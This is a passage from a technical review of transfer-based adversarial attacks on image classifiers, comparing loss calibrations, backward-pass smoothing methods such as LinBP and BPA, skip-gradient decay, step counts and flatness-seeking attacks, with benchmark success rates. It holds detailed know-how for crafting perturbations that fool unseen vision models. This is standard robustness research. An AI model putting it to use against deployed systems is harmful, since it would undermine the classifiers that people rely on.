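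A scaled margin of 1 is also not necessarily the best choice for transfer. Margin calibration did well when the network already ranked the chosen class highly, but in 2023 its success on DenseNet-121 fell to 23.0% when the chosen class was ranked last, compared with 62.5% for $T = 10$ and 66.3% for angle calibration. One possible reason is that early in such an attack the two largest logits both belong to other classes, so the gap between them doesn't reflect how far behind the chosen class is. If those two logits are nearly tied, dividing by the gap makes the softmax very sharp, a problem that a fixed temperature avoids because it doesn't depend on the gap.

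### Later work on the same losses

Picking a calibration for each new surrogate is awkward in a real transfer attack because the attacker gets no feedback from the target. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), a follow-up from the same group, raises this objection to the earlier calibrations and instead normalises the logits using a Gaussian distribution. It reports higher targeted success than the logit loss.

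*S4ST* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) adopts margin calibration as its default loss and works on a different part of the attack, the input transformation. Its experiments show that margin calibration achieves little without such a transformation. Liu, Peng and colleagues attacked 14 networks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and 900 iterations. With margin calibration, momentum and gradient blurring, but no input transformation, the average targeted success rate was 0.8%. Adding input diversity raised it to 22.4%, and their own transformation, which combines random rescaling of the image with colour changes and separate treatment of blocks, raised it to 83.0%. All the attacks in Weng and colleagues' main comparison included input diversity, so the gains they report from rescaling the logits came on top of a transformation that the attack already needed.

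Liu and colleagues also tested whether larger gradients are associated with better transfer. When they varied the strength of a single transformation, gradient size and transfer often increased together, but the correlation across different transformations was weak. This fits the first-order account of transfer, in which only the direction of the surrogate's gradient matters.

T-MIFPE, the 2025 refinement of MIFPE, is an obvious choice of loss to try on a surrogate. Yu and colleagues work out the best scale for targeted and untargeted attacks, both before and after the attack succeeds. But their experiments are all untargeted and white-box, so they don't test transfer.

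Their rule for an untargeted attack that has already succeeded gives some reason for doubt. It scales the logits up until the true class's softmax probability is just short of underflow, which in single precision means a scaled gap of about 103 between the true class and the leading wrong class. Suppose the surrogate gives "dog" a logit of 12, "frog" 11 and the true class, "cat", 8. The rule multiplies the logits by about 26, and the weight on "frog" becomes roughly $6 \times 10^{-12}$ of the weight on "dog". Dividing by ten, as in the 2020 transfer tests, would leave "frog" with 90% of the weight on "dog". Once the surrogate is fooled, T-MIFPE would push almost exclusively towards the surrogate's preferred wrong class, which does no harm in a white-box test but would hurt transfer if the target is easier to push towards "frog".

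## Smoothing ReLU and max pooling on the surrogate

In white-box tests, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) found that smoothing ReLU and max pooling usually changed adversarial accuracy by about one percentage point. Similar changes to a surrogate have doubled the success rate of transfer attacks. These changes may correct a misleading gradient or make the perturbation less specific to the surrogate.

### How the gradient gets cut off

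Take a network with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_d$ and ReLU function $\sigma$, so that $f(x) = W_d^T \sigma(W_{d-1}^T \cdots \sigma(W_1^T x))$. Backpropagation starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits $z$ and multiplies its way back to the input:

$$\nabla_x \ell = W_1 M_1 W_2 M_2 \cdots M_{d-1} W_d\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}$$

Each $M_i$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active ReLU unit and a 0 for every inactive one. Max pooling also adds a zero for every value in a window except the largest.

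These zeros are correct for tiny changes to the image. If a unit's input is −0.1, such a change has no effect on its output. The zero becomes misleading only over a larger step. If the attack raises that input by 0.3, the output goes from 0 to 0.2, an average slope of 0.67. For a unit whose input is −3, the same rise leaves the output at 0, so the zero is still correct.

Altering only the backward pass, as the 2020 fix does, leaves the surrogate's predictions and loss unchanged.

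### Linear backpropagation and BPA

*Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2020) builds on the hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples transfer because networks behave almost linearly. It introduces linear backpropagation (LinBP). From a chosen layer onwards, LinBP leaves out the matrices $M_i$, as if every ReLU unit were on. On ResNet-50, the paper applies it to the last eight residual blocks.

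A residual block adds the output of a small sub-network, the residual branch, to the block's own input, which travels along a skip connection. Removing the zeros from the branch would let its gradient swamp the one from the skip connection, so LinBP scales it back to its original size. It replaces the block's derivative, $1 + W_i M_i W_{i+1}$, with

$$1 + \alpha_i W_i W_{i+1}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\|W_i M_i W_{i+1}\|_2}{\|W_i W_{i+1}\|_2}$$

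The Backward Propagation Attack (BPA), from Wang, Tong and He (2023), in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, lets gradient through more selectively. For ReLU it uses the derivative of SiLU, a smooth activation function equal to $u \cdot s(u)$, where $s(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$:

$$\frac{d}{du}\big(u\, s(u)\big) = s(u)\big(1 + u\,(1 - s(u))\big)$$

The derivatives compare as follows, with the softplus version from 2020 included.

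| Input to the unit | ReLU | Softplus (2020) | LinBP | BPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0.002 | 1 | −0.09 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.07 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 1.09 |

BPA therefore treats ReLU much like the 2020 fix does, and LinBP differs from both. LinBP passes the full gradient through a unit whose input is −3, even though that input would have to increase a lot before the unit had any effect.

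For max pooling, BPA shares the gradient within each window $w$ using a softmax:

$$\frac{\partial z_{k+1}}{\partial z_{k,i}} = \frac{e^{t z_{k,i}}}{\sum_{v \in w} e^{t v}}$$

Here the temperature $t$ multiplies the values, so a larger $t$ makes the softmax sharper. If a window contains 1.0, 0.9 and two zeros, the two largest values get 73% and 27% of the gradient at $t = 10$, and 38% and 34% at $t = 1$. The shares add up to 1 for any $t$. Wang, Tong and He used $t = 10$ for ResNet-50 and $t = 1$ for VGG-19.

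### Results with a ResNet-50 surrogate

The 2023 experiment used ten steps of PGD on ResNet-50 with a budget of 8/255 and 5,000 ImageNet pictures that all nine targets classified correctly. The table shows success rates in %. The ensemble-trained target is an Inception-ResNet-v2 that underwent ensemble adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples made on several other networks.

| Backward pass | DenseNet | Inception-v3 | Ensemble-trained target | Average of nine targets |
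|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 36.86 | 16.34 | 5.52 | 17.6 |
| LinBP | 59.34 | 27.22 | 7.88 | 29.3 |
| BPA, ReLU only | 62.80 | 29.38 | 8.90 | 31.0 |
| BPA, max pooling only | 44.66 | 20.26 | 7.74 | 21.7 |
| BPA, both | 70.70 | 35.36 | 12.40 | 37.1 |

BPA more than doubled the average, although seven in eight attacks still failed against the ensemble-trained target. Most of BPA's lead over LinBP comes from smoothing max pooling, since the lead is 1.7 points with the ReLU change alone. ResNet-50 has only one max-pooling layer, but smoothing it added 4.1 points by itself and 6.1 on top of the ReLU change.

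Smoothing the backward pass also helps targeted attacks. In a 2023 test with the logit loss and 300 steps of PGD, the success rate on DenseNet was 4.48% with the ordinary backward pass, 16.08% with LinBP and 23.76% with BPA. So smoothing helps even when the loss already avoids the stalling that cross-entropy causes late in an attack.

LinBP's benefit is less consistent across experiments. In 2020, Guo and colleagues used it with a VGG-19 surrogate on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, and raised PGD's success on a wide residual network from 74.94% to 95.42%. In 2023, Wang, Tong and He tested the same kind of surrogate with the same budget, and success rose only from 65.94% to 67.88%. The number of steps may explain some of the difference, as Guo and colleagues ran 100 steps in their main CIFAR-10 tests and Wang, Tong and He normally ran ten.

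### Does blocked gradient cause poor transfer?

Wang, Tong and He argue that the zeros ReLU and max pooling introduce into the gradient harm transfer because they discard information about the loss. They tested this by blocking more of the gradient, and then by restoring some of what the network blocks. The figures here are from 2023 and cover attacks from ResNet-50 on DenseNet that match their MI-FGSM results.

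| Share of entries changed | Extra gradient masked | ReLU zeros replaced by ones | Max-pooling zeros replaced by ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.26 | 51.26 | 51.30 |
| 30% | 50.94 | 59.30 | 57.16 |
| 50% | 49.52 | 60.74 | 54.40 |
| 90% | 39.82 | 60.42 | 48.98 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 60.44 | 48.34 |

Masking lowers transfer, but surprisingly little. Deleting a random half of the gradient between two stages of the network lowered it by less than two points. Transfer collapses at 100% masking, but this isn't evidence about the cause, because there is no gradient left to follow. Random masking also adds noise, and almost any corruption of the gradient should do some harm.

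Restoring gradient through ReLU is better evidence. Replacing half the zeros in ReLU's derivative with ones produced nearly all of the gain, which stayed level as more were replaced. LinBP does roughly the same as replacing all of them, so the extra ones seem neither to help nor to hurt on this surrogate.

With max pooling, the average success rate over the nine targets peaked at a replacement rate of about 0.3. At a rate of 1.0, it was 26.0%, slightly below the 26.7% for the unchanged backward pass. But on the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2, success rose from 8.68% to 13.40% at a rate of 0.3 and then to 14.56% at 0.8.

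The result also depends on the attack. With PGD, the 0.3 replacement left the nine-target average at 17.6%, while BPA's softmax raised it to 21.7%. In that case, the restored gradient has to go to values that were close to the largest in their window.

### Is the altered gradient more accurate?

To show that BPA's gradient is a better guide to the loss, Wang, Tong and He define a quantity called relevance:

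$$\frac{J(x + \varepsilon \nabla_x J) - J(x)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $J$ is the loss. On 1,000 images in 2023, ordinary backpropagation scored 149.23 and BPA scored 240.51.

This formula gives longer gradients higher scores. Let $g$ be the true gradient and $\tilde g$ the altered one. For a small step, the score is about $g \cdot \tilde g$, so doubling the length of $\tilde g$ doubles the score, even though PGD doesn't use the gradient's length. Once that length is divided out, only the cosine between the two gradients matters, as in the first-order account of transfer. The cosine is largest when $\tilde g$ points the same way as $g$, so for a small enough step no altered gradient can score higher than the true one. BPA's score is 1.6 times higher, which a gradient 1.6 times as long in the same direction would also produce.

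An altered gradient can still be the better guide over a larger step, because units switch along the way. Li, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*, work this out for LinBP on a network with one hidden layer of $n$ ReLU units and random weights. In their model, the attacker tries to reach an ideal adversarial example $x^*$ by reducing the squared difference between the network's outputs at $x$ and at $x^*$. The expected gradients under ordinary backpropagation and LinBP are

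$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla_x \ell] = \frac{n}{2}(x - x^*) + \frac{n}{2\pi}\Big(\Theta x^* - \frac{\|x^*\|}{\|x\|}\sin\Theta\; x\Big), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\tilde\nabla_x \ell] = \frac{n}{2}(x - x^*)$$

where $\Theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $x^*$. A step against the LinBP gradient heads straight for $x^*$. The ordinary gradient has an extra term because it leaves out units that are off at $x$ but on at $x^*$. If the two points are perpendicular and equally long, that term turns the gradient by about 9 degrees.

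This fix works, at least for random weights and small steps, and it also helps on trained networks. In a 2021 experiment, five white-box steps of iterated FGSM fooled a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 on 66.97% of images with ordinary backpropagation and 90.23% with LinBP. After 500 steps, both reached 100%, so LinBP made the white-box attack faster without raising its final success rate.

### Success on the surrogate and on other models

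Faster convergence can't explain the gains in transfer, because they remain when the ordinary attack has had plenty of steps. In 2020, Guo and colleagues ran iterated FGSM on ImageNet for 300 steps, by which point its success had levelled off. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 0.03, ordinary backpropagation and LinBP both fooled the surrogate on every image, but their average success rates on five other networks were 22.18% and 46.24%, respectively.

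Single-step FGSM is a useful comparison because its white-box success leaves room for improvement. In 2020, on the same surrogate and with the same budget, LinBP raised FGSM's white-box success from 84.38% to 88.56% and its average transfer success from 26.24% to 28.60%. This transfer gain of about two points is much smaller than the 24-point gain for the baseline attack that already had white-box success on every image.

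On other surrogates, LinBP weakens the white-box attack but improves transfer. In 2020 results with Inception-v3 and a budget of 4/255, it lowered PGD's white-box success from 99.96% to 96.28% but raised its average success on other networks from 12.07% to 19.90%. When the attack had to produce a chosen class, LinBP cut white-box success from 98.42% to 4.04%, which makes it hard to describe LinBP as repairing the gradient.

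The figures for BPA come from the 2026 image-classification benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which includes the surrogate among the models it tests. All the attacks in this table use MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. The skip gradient method alters the gradient inside residual blocks. Success rates are in %, and the last column shows results for an adversarially trained model.

| Backward pass | ResNet-50 (white-box) | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained |
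|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 |
| Skip gradient method | 100.0 | 73.2 | 18.9 | 41.3 |
| LinBP | 100.0 | 87.7 | 18.9 | 41.3 |
| BPA | 96.2 | 96.9 | 41.4 | 43.9 |

BPA's success rate fell 3.7 points on the surrogate and rose 39 points on VGG-16, where it ended slightly higher than on the surrogate. If BPA only repaired the gradient, it should not have weakened the white-box attack. But a success rate near 100% doesn't show how far an attack pushed images past the decision boundary, so comparing the surrogate's final loss under each attack would help. If BPA's images have a lower loss on the surrogate and still transfer better, a stronger white-box attack can't be the reason.

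In 2020, Guo and colleagues also removed ReLUs from the network itself, which changed the forward pass too. They deleted every ReLU in the last two blocks of a VGG-19 they had trained on CIFAR-10. Iterated FGSM on this altered network fooled the original VGG-19 on 90.86% of images, down from 99.96%, but its success on a wide residual network rose from 64.32% to 76.70%. With the best amount of further training, success on the wide residual network reached 91.36%, almost the same as LinBP's 91.60%. They chose that amount by looking at the targets, which a real attacker couldn't do. The attack used the exact gradient of a more linear network, so the improvement doesn't depend on correcting the backward pass.

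The evidence suggests that iterated attacks transfer better mainly because of generalization, though repair also matters when the attack takes only a few steps. One plausible mechanism, which nobody has shown directly, is that the pattern of units switched on and off for a given picture depends on the details of a network's training, and an iterated attack with the ordinary gradient can exploit that pattern very precisely. LinBP ignores the pattern in the later layers, which may leave directions that depend more on the weights and that other networks share.

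It also makes the small white-box effect from 2020 less puzzling. On Lee and Chandrakasan's small network, smoothing lowered accuracy under PGD with a budget of 4/255 from 2.55% to 2.54%. The baseline attack had left almost no accuracy to remove, and a white-box test doesn't measure whether a perturbation works on more networks. Lee and Chandrakasan's main transfer comparisons combined smoothing with the vanishing-loss fix, so smoothing's share of those gains is unknown and could be larger than the white-box results suggest.

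The closest later test of softplus on a surrogate is the Intrinsic Adversarial Attack, which replaces ReLU with softplus and also scales the residual branches. In the 2026 benchmark, it fooled VGG-16 on 81.7% of images, compared with 57.9% for plain MI-FGSM. That benchmark doesn't test the two changes separately either.

None of the backward-pass methods was very effective against the adversarially trained target. DRA, an attack that fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients better match those of the true data distribution, reached 70.8% on it.

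### Transferring better with less gradient

If blocked gradient were the whole problem, throwing away more of it should always hurt. Skip-connection methods show otherwise. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, extend the skip gradient method (SGM), which several of them had introduced in 2020. It multiplies the gradient by a decay factor $\gamma$ whenever it passes through a residual branch $f_i$, and leaves the skip connections alone:

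$$\nabla_x \ell = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_L} \prod_{i=0}^{L-1} \Big(\gamma \frac{\partial f_{i+1}}{\partial z_i} + 1\Big) \frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}$$

With $\gamma = 0.6$, a path through one residual branch keeps 60% of its weight, a path through two keeps 36%, and the path through only skip connections keeps 100%.

The motivating experiment for SGM attacked VGG-19 using ResNet-18 as the surrogate. Dropping the gradient from the last two residual branches altogether raised the success rate from 52.52% to 62.10%. In the main tests from 2024, with a budget of 16/255, SGM raised PGD's success rate against VGG-16 from 45.00% to 58.68%, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. SGM's gradients are deliberately less faithful to the surrogate, because SGM discounts contributions that ordinary backpropagation computes correctly.

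SGM also works on networks without skip connections if they have paths of different lengths. In Inception-v3, whose blocks have several parallel branches, SGM applies $\gamma$ once for each convolutional layer on a branch. With this method, the success rate of PGD attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to VGG-16 rose from 29.74% to 45.43% in 2024 experiments.

Wang, Mo and colleagues suggest that SGM turns the attack towards directions that move an image away from the training distribution, which should confuse many models at once. They prove that some $\gamma$ below 1 can align the attack with these directions, but only for a two-dimensional residual model with two classes, a hinge loss and restrictions on its derivatives. The proof gives a possible reason for generalization, but does not establish that this is what happens in ResNet-50.

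SGM and BPA can be combined, even though SGM suppresses gradient and BPA restores it. In a 2023 test, PGD attacks crafted on ResNet-50 succeeded against DenseNet on 51.66% of images with SGM, 70.70% with BPA and 77.66% with both. The paths that carry the gradient apparently matter more than how much of it reaches the input.

### Transformers and smooth activations

Vision transformers usually have no ReLU or max pooling. Their standard activation is GELU, a smooth function shaped much like SiLU, so the ordinary gradient already lets some signal through units with slightly negative inputs. Wang, Tong and He therefore warn that BPA may not apply directly to transformers. On a convolutional network that already uses SiLU, such as EfficientNet, BPA's change to ReLU would have no effect.

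BPA also works against transformer targets. In the 2026 benchmark, using it on a ResNet-50 surrogate raised the attack success rate on Swin from 28.1% to 65.3% and nearly tripled it on ViT. The target's activation function doesn't limit the method, because the attacker never backpropagates through the target.

A smooth activation doesn't by itself make a transformer a good surrogate. In Wang, Mo and colleagues' 2024 tests, plain PGD fooled VGG-16 on 16.34% of images when the surrogate was ViT-B and 45.00% when it was ResNet-50, though the two surrogates differ in far more than their activations. SGM raised the figure for ViT-B to 21.04%. It applies easily to transformers because each block has a skip connection around the attention module and another around the following layers.

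The benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers several newer attacks on transformer surrogates. According to its descriptions, these attacks alter attention, tokens or the paths between layers, and none replaces the derivative of the activation function. One ignores the gradient through the attention branch and randomly drops patches of the perturbation. It fooled its ViT surrogate on 95.3% of images and ResNet-50 on 47.3%. Virtual Dense Connection leaves the forward pass unchanged and adds routes for gradient from deeper layers. Its success rates on the same two models were 100.0% and 51.6%.

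LL2S, the strongest of these attacks in the 2026 results, changes more than the backward pass. Among other changes, it makes attention sparser and shuffles attention heads. It reached 76.8% on ResNet-50 while fooling the surrogate on 99.3% of images. There is good evidence that changing the internal computation of a transformer surrogate improves transfer, but no attack in the benchmark is a direct counterpart to the ReLU and max-pooling fixes.

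## Adding curvature information and iterations on the surrogate

Of the fixes, the curvature-based start carries over least. When Lee and Chandrakasan started PGD along the approximate top eigenvector of the surrogate's Hessian in 2020, the target's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The start did best with the surrogate that had excessive weight decay, the kind of network it was designed for. There it added an average of 0.88 points to the 2.90 that the other two fixes gained. The paper gives no transfer results for the BFGS start.

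The starting point had little room to improve the attack in this test. The network had seemed robust to PGD with five gradient computations, but the transfer attacks used nine. In white-box tests from 2020 with nine computations and the same $L_2$ budget of 0.5, baseline PGD with five random starts reduced the network's accuracy to 2.79%. Finding the starting point also uses up two of the nine computations.

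### Why the surrogate's curvature may mean little to the target

Let $u$ be the top eigenvector of the surrogate's Hessian, and let $g$ and $H$ be the target's gradient and Hessian. Starting at $x + \varepsilon u$ changes the target's loss by about

$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon\, u \cdot g + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\, u^\top H u, \qquad u^\top H u = \sum_i \mu_i\, (u \cdot v_i)^2$$

where $v_i$ and $\mu_i$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $H$. The cosines in the second formula are squared. If the two models' gradients have a cosine of 0.3, a gradient step keeps 30% of its white-box effect. If their top eigenvectors have a cosine of 0.3, the start picks up only 9% of the target's largest curvature.

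The start is also equally likely to be $u$ or $-u$, because it comes from multiplying the Hessian by a random vector $d$, and $-d$ is as likely as $d$. To first order, the start therefore lowers the loss about half the time, and PGD then has to use some of its remaining steps to reverse the decrease.

It is also worth asking where the curvature comes from. A ReLU network is linear until a unit switches, so for very small changes all the curvature comes from the softmax. With two classes, the surrogate's Hessian is then

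$$H_s = p_1 p_2\, w w^\top, \qquad w = \nabla_x (z_1 - z_2)$$

and its top eigenvector points along $w$, which is also the direction of the gradient, up to sign. In this case the start contains no directional information that an ordinary step lacks. Any further curvature comes from units that switch between the two points at which the attacker computes gradients, and that pattern probably depends on the details of the surrogate's training. Lee and Chandrakasan didn't measure how much each source contributes.

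### The case for one step

Doubts about iterating on a surrogate predate the fix. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) compared attacks on fairly similar ImageNet models and found that many-step attacks transferred somewhat less well than one-step attacks. Iteration was far stronger in white-box tests. A network they trained on one-step examples kept 73.9% accuracy against a one-step attack with a budget of 16/255, but 1.5% against the iterated version. Results like these led to a common belief that white-box strength comes at the expense of transfer.

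In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, FGSM also transferred better from ResNet-50 than ten steps of iterated FGSM. They attribute the difference to overfitting. In their explanation, the first steps follow directions that many models share, and later steps exploit details of the surrogate.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023) found that FGSM transferred better than iterated FGSM with four or more steps. It assumes that directions computed near the clean image transfer best, because images from later steps lie outside the models' training data.

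A more formal account comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*. They divide a perturbation into regions and ask how much two regions achieve together beyond what they achieve separately. If changing region $a$ raises the loss by 1, changing region $b$ raises it by 1, and changing both raises it by 5, their interaction is 3. For a loss that is quadratic near the image, and regions of one pixel value each, the interaction is

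$$I_{ab} = \delta_a H_{ab}\, \delta_b$$

so it depends on the surrogate's curvature. Their 2022 theorems state that many-step attacks generally produce larger interactions than one-step attacks, and that their perturbations transfer less well. The theory suggests another reason to doubt the eigenvector start, because $u^\top H_s u$ includes the interactions between every pair of pixels in $u$. The start picks the direction in which this sum is largest.

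They trace the problem to models disagreeing about which class ranks second. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 targeted tests by Weng and colleagues, in which attacks aimed at the second-ranked class transferred best. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the theory covers untargeted attacks, but the explanation needs a direct test in which the attacker knows both models' rankings.

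### The case for more steps

*Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) argues that iterated FGSM transfers poorly because it takes too few steps. Researchers usually set the number of steps to $\varepsilon/\alpha$, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget and $\alpha$ is the step size. A pixel then moves by the full $\varepsilon$ only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. If the sign is positive on eight steps out of ten and negative on two, the pixel ends at $0.6\varepsilon$. The iterated attack therefore makes a smaller perturbation than FGSM, which moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$.

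In their 2022 tests with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, transfer improved as they added steps, then levelled off above FGSM's transfer rate. Larger steps also helped. Transfer correlated strongly with the $L_2$ length of the perturbation, but length can't be the whole explanation, because FGSM's perturbations are almost as long as possible and still transferred less well than those made with enough steps.

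The 2026 benchmark used the convention they criticise, ten steps of 1.6/255 with a budget of 16/255. Its iterated attack fooled Inception-v3 on 17.7% of images. With the same budget and type of surrogate but 20 steps of 4/255, Zhang, Benz and colleagues reached 34.8% in 2022. The trained weights may differ, so the step settings may not explain the whole gap, but the benchmark is weak evidence that iteration itself causes overfitting.

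More steps don't always reverse the result, though. In 2020 tests on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03, Guo and colleagues found that 100 steps of iterated FGSM fooled a wide residual network on 64.32% of images, against 39.52% for FGSM. On ImageNet with the same budget, their one-step attack still beat the iterated attack by about four points on average, even though the iterated attack took 300 steps of 1/255. Those steps add up to far more than the budget allows, so a shortage of steps can't be the reason.

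*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) used 50 iterations instead of 10 and raised the success rate on undefended models by an average of 6.9%. Large steps worked better on those models, while small steps worked better on defended ones.

The evidence that long runs help is much clearer for targeted attacks. With the logit loss, Weng and colleagues' 2023 attack from ResNet-50 made DenseNet-121 predict the chosen class on 31.4% of images after 20 steps, 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. On VGG-16 the figures were 23.8%, 55.0% and 62.4%. Stopping after 20 steps would have missed more than half of the successes on both targets. This supports the 2021 argument by Zhao, Liu and Larson that earlier targeted attacks had stopped too soon.

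### What counts as a stronger attack

Zhang, Benz and colleagues also object to measuring an attack's strength by success rate alone, and instead use the true class's rank after the attack. On ImageNet, a rank of 2 means one wrong class scores above the true one, and a rank of 1,000 means all 999 do.

A 2022 study compared three losses, using 20 steps of iterated FGSM on ResNet-50. One was the Carlini–Wagner loss, which pushes towards the leading wrong class. Another was relative cross-entropy, which subtracts the average cross-entropy over all classes and so pushes equally towards every wrong class, as rescaling the logits with a very large $T$ does. All three fooled the surrogate on every image. The last two columns are averages over five other networks.

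| Loss | True class's rank on surrogate | True class's rank on targets | Success on targets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 391 | 17 | 69.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 753 | 37 | 69.8 |
| Relative cross-entropy | 1,000 | 76 | 71.3 |

The stronger attack clearly transfers better when measured by the true class's rank, but all three attacks have nearly the same success rate. On CIFAR-10 in 2022, relative cross-entropy pushed the true class's average rank on a 20-layer residual network from 6.23 to 8.23 but slightly lowered success, from 99.5% to 99.1%. Adversarial accuracy depends only on whether the true class ranks first, so most of this extra strength doesn't affect it.

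The dispute is therefore partly about definitions. An attack can push the true class further down the ranking on every model without fooling many more of them. Neither side has shown that white-box strength generally helps or harms transfer.

### Steadying the gradient

If later steps follow details of the surrogate, an attacker can keep iterating but follow a smoother gradient. MI-FGSM does this with momentum, a running sum of past gradients:

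$$m_{s+1} = \mu\, m_s + \frac{\nabla_x \ell(x^{(s)})}{\|\nabla_x \ell(x^{(s)})\|_1}, \qquad x^{(s+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(s)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(m_{s+1})\big)$$

The decay factor $\mu$ is usually 1, so MI-FGSM follows the sign of the running sum of normalised gradients. Suppose one pixel's normalised gradients over four steps are 3, −1, 2 and −1. Iterated FGSM moves the pixel up, down, up and down, returning it to where it began. The running sums are 3, 2, 4 and 3, so MI-FGSM moves it up four times. Momentum makes the perturbation larger here, so some of its benefit could come from using more of the budget.

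Variance tuning looks at gradients around the current image as well. It defines the difference between their average and the gradient at the image itself,

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\nabla_x \ell(x')\big] - \nabla_x \ell(x)$$

where $x'$ is a random point near $x$. VMI-FGSM adds this correction before updating the momentum:

$$m_{s+1} = \mu\, m_s + \frac{\nabla_x \ell(x^{(s)}) + V(x^{(s)})}{\|\nabla_x \ell(x^{(s)}) + V(x^{(s)})\|_1}$$

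In this form, which is the one in the 2026 benchmark, the gradient at $x^{(s)}$ cancels and leaves only the neighbourhood average. The attack is climbing a blurred version of the surrogate's loss. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in each pixel value, the blurred loss is approximately

$$\ell(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, \mathrm{tr}(H_s)$$

The trace is negative at a peak and more negative at a sharp one, so blurring lowers sharp peaks more than flat ones.

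### Looking for flat regions

Other attacks seek flatness directly. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) introduced RAP, which looks for a point where the loss stays high even after the worst small change $n$:

$$\max_{x'} \; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_n} \ell(x' + n)$$

If a sharp peak has a loss of 8 that falls to 1 nearby, and a flat one has a loss of 5 that falls to 4, RAP scores the flat one higher. The usual argument is that the target's peaks are probably in slightly different places from the surrogate's, so a point on a narrow surrogate peak may miss the target's peak.

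Another approach penalises the length of the gradient by maximising $\ell(x) - \lambda\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_2$. With $d$ as the gradient divided by its length, the gradient of this objective is $\nabla_x \ell(x) - \lambda H_s d$, and two ordinary gradients are enough to approximate it:

$$\Big(1 - \frac{\lambda}{r}\Big)\nabla_x \ell(x) + \frac{\lambda}{r}\, \nabla_x \ell(x - r d)$$

for a small distance $r$. The eigenvector start uses the same kind of Hessian product to find high curvature, while the penalty subtracts it to avoid steep regions.

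These aims are compatible, because an attack can start in a curved region and still end on a flat peak. The curved start may help it leave a plateau where the loss hardly changes, but the fix does not steer the attack towards a flat peak.

The table shows success rates (%) from the 2026 benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. GNP and PGN penalise the gradient's length, and MEF searches for flat regions by sampling bad points nearby. GI-FGSM initialises the momentum with several large steps before the attack begins. The last column excludes the surrogate.

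| Attack | ResNet-50 (white-box) | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained | Average of 12 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 40.0 | 28.7 |
| Iterated FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 39.7 | 21.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 | 33.1 |
| GI-FGSM | 100.0 | 72.6 | 18.9 | 40.8 | 40.1 |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6 | 70.8 | 31.9 | 41.9 | 48.8 |
| RAP | 99.9 | 87.8 | 23.8 | 42.9 | 49.8 |
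| GNP | 100.0 | 68.9 | 16.9 | 41.2 | 38.9 |
| PGN | 98.7 | 88.7 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 68.2 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 47.6 | 75.7 |

Every iterated attack almost always fools the surrogate, but their average success rates on other models range from 21.7% to 75.7%. GI-FGSM's seven-point gain over MI-FGSM suggests that extra computation at the start can improve transfer when it is used to accumulate gradients.

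The case for flatness is good but incomplete. PGN does far better than GNP, which has a similar aim, so the penalty alone probably doesn't explain PGN's success. Several of these attacks also compute many gradients per step. Averaging gradients over 20 nearby points takes 20 times as much computation as one gradient, and the benchmark equalises the number of steps, not the computation.

Even weak attacks succeed about 40% of the time on the adversarially trained model, probably mostly because it misclassifies many of the images even when they are unaltered. PGN's 49.0% would then be a rise of about nine points.

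### How many steps to run

An evaluator can run one long attack and save the images after, say, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 300 steps. For each set, the evaluator records the surrogate's loss, the perturbation's $L_2$ length and the success rate on a few validation models other than the surrogate and the target.

| Surrogate's loss | Success on validation models | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Still rising | Still rising | Optimisation is incomplete, so run more steps |
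| Still rising | Falling | The attack is overfitting, so stop earlier or steady the gradient |
| Level | Level | More steps won't help, so change the loss or the surrogate |

The surrogate's success rate often reaches 100% within a few steps, so it is a poor substitute for the surrogate's loss here. For the same reason, the early-stopping check from Pintor and colleagues is useful on a surrogate only if it tracks the loss.

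The 2022 RAP tests include examples of the first two rows, in targeted attacks from ResNet-50 on Inception-v3. When the attack averaged gradients over rescaled copies of the image, its success rate fell from 2.6% after 100 steps to 1.8% after 400. With RAP added, the rate rose from 6.6% to 9.3% over the same interval. At ten steps, RAP was slightly behind (0.2% against 0.3%), so a comparison that short would have ranked the two in the wrong order. The best result for this attack, 10.5%, came from a version that started without RAP and switched it on later.

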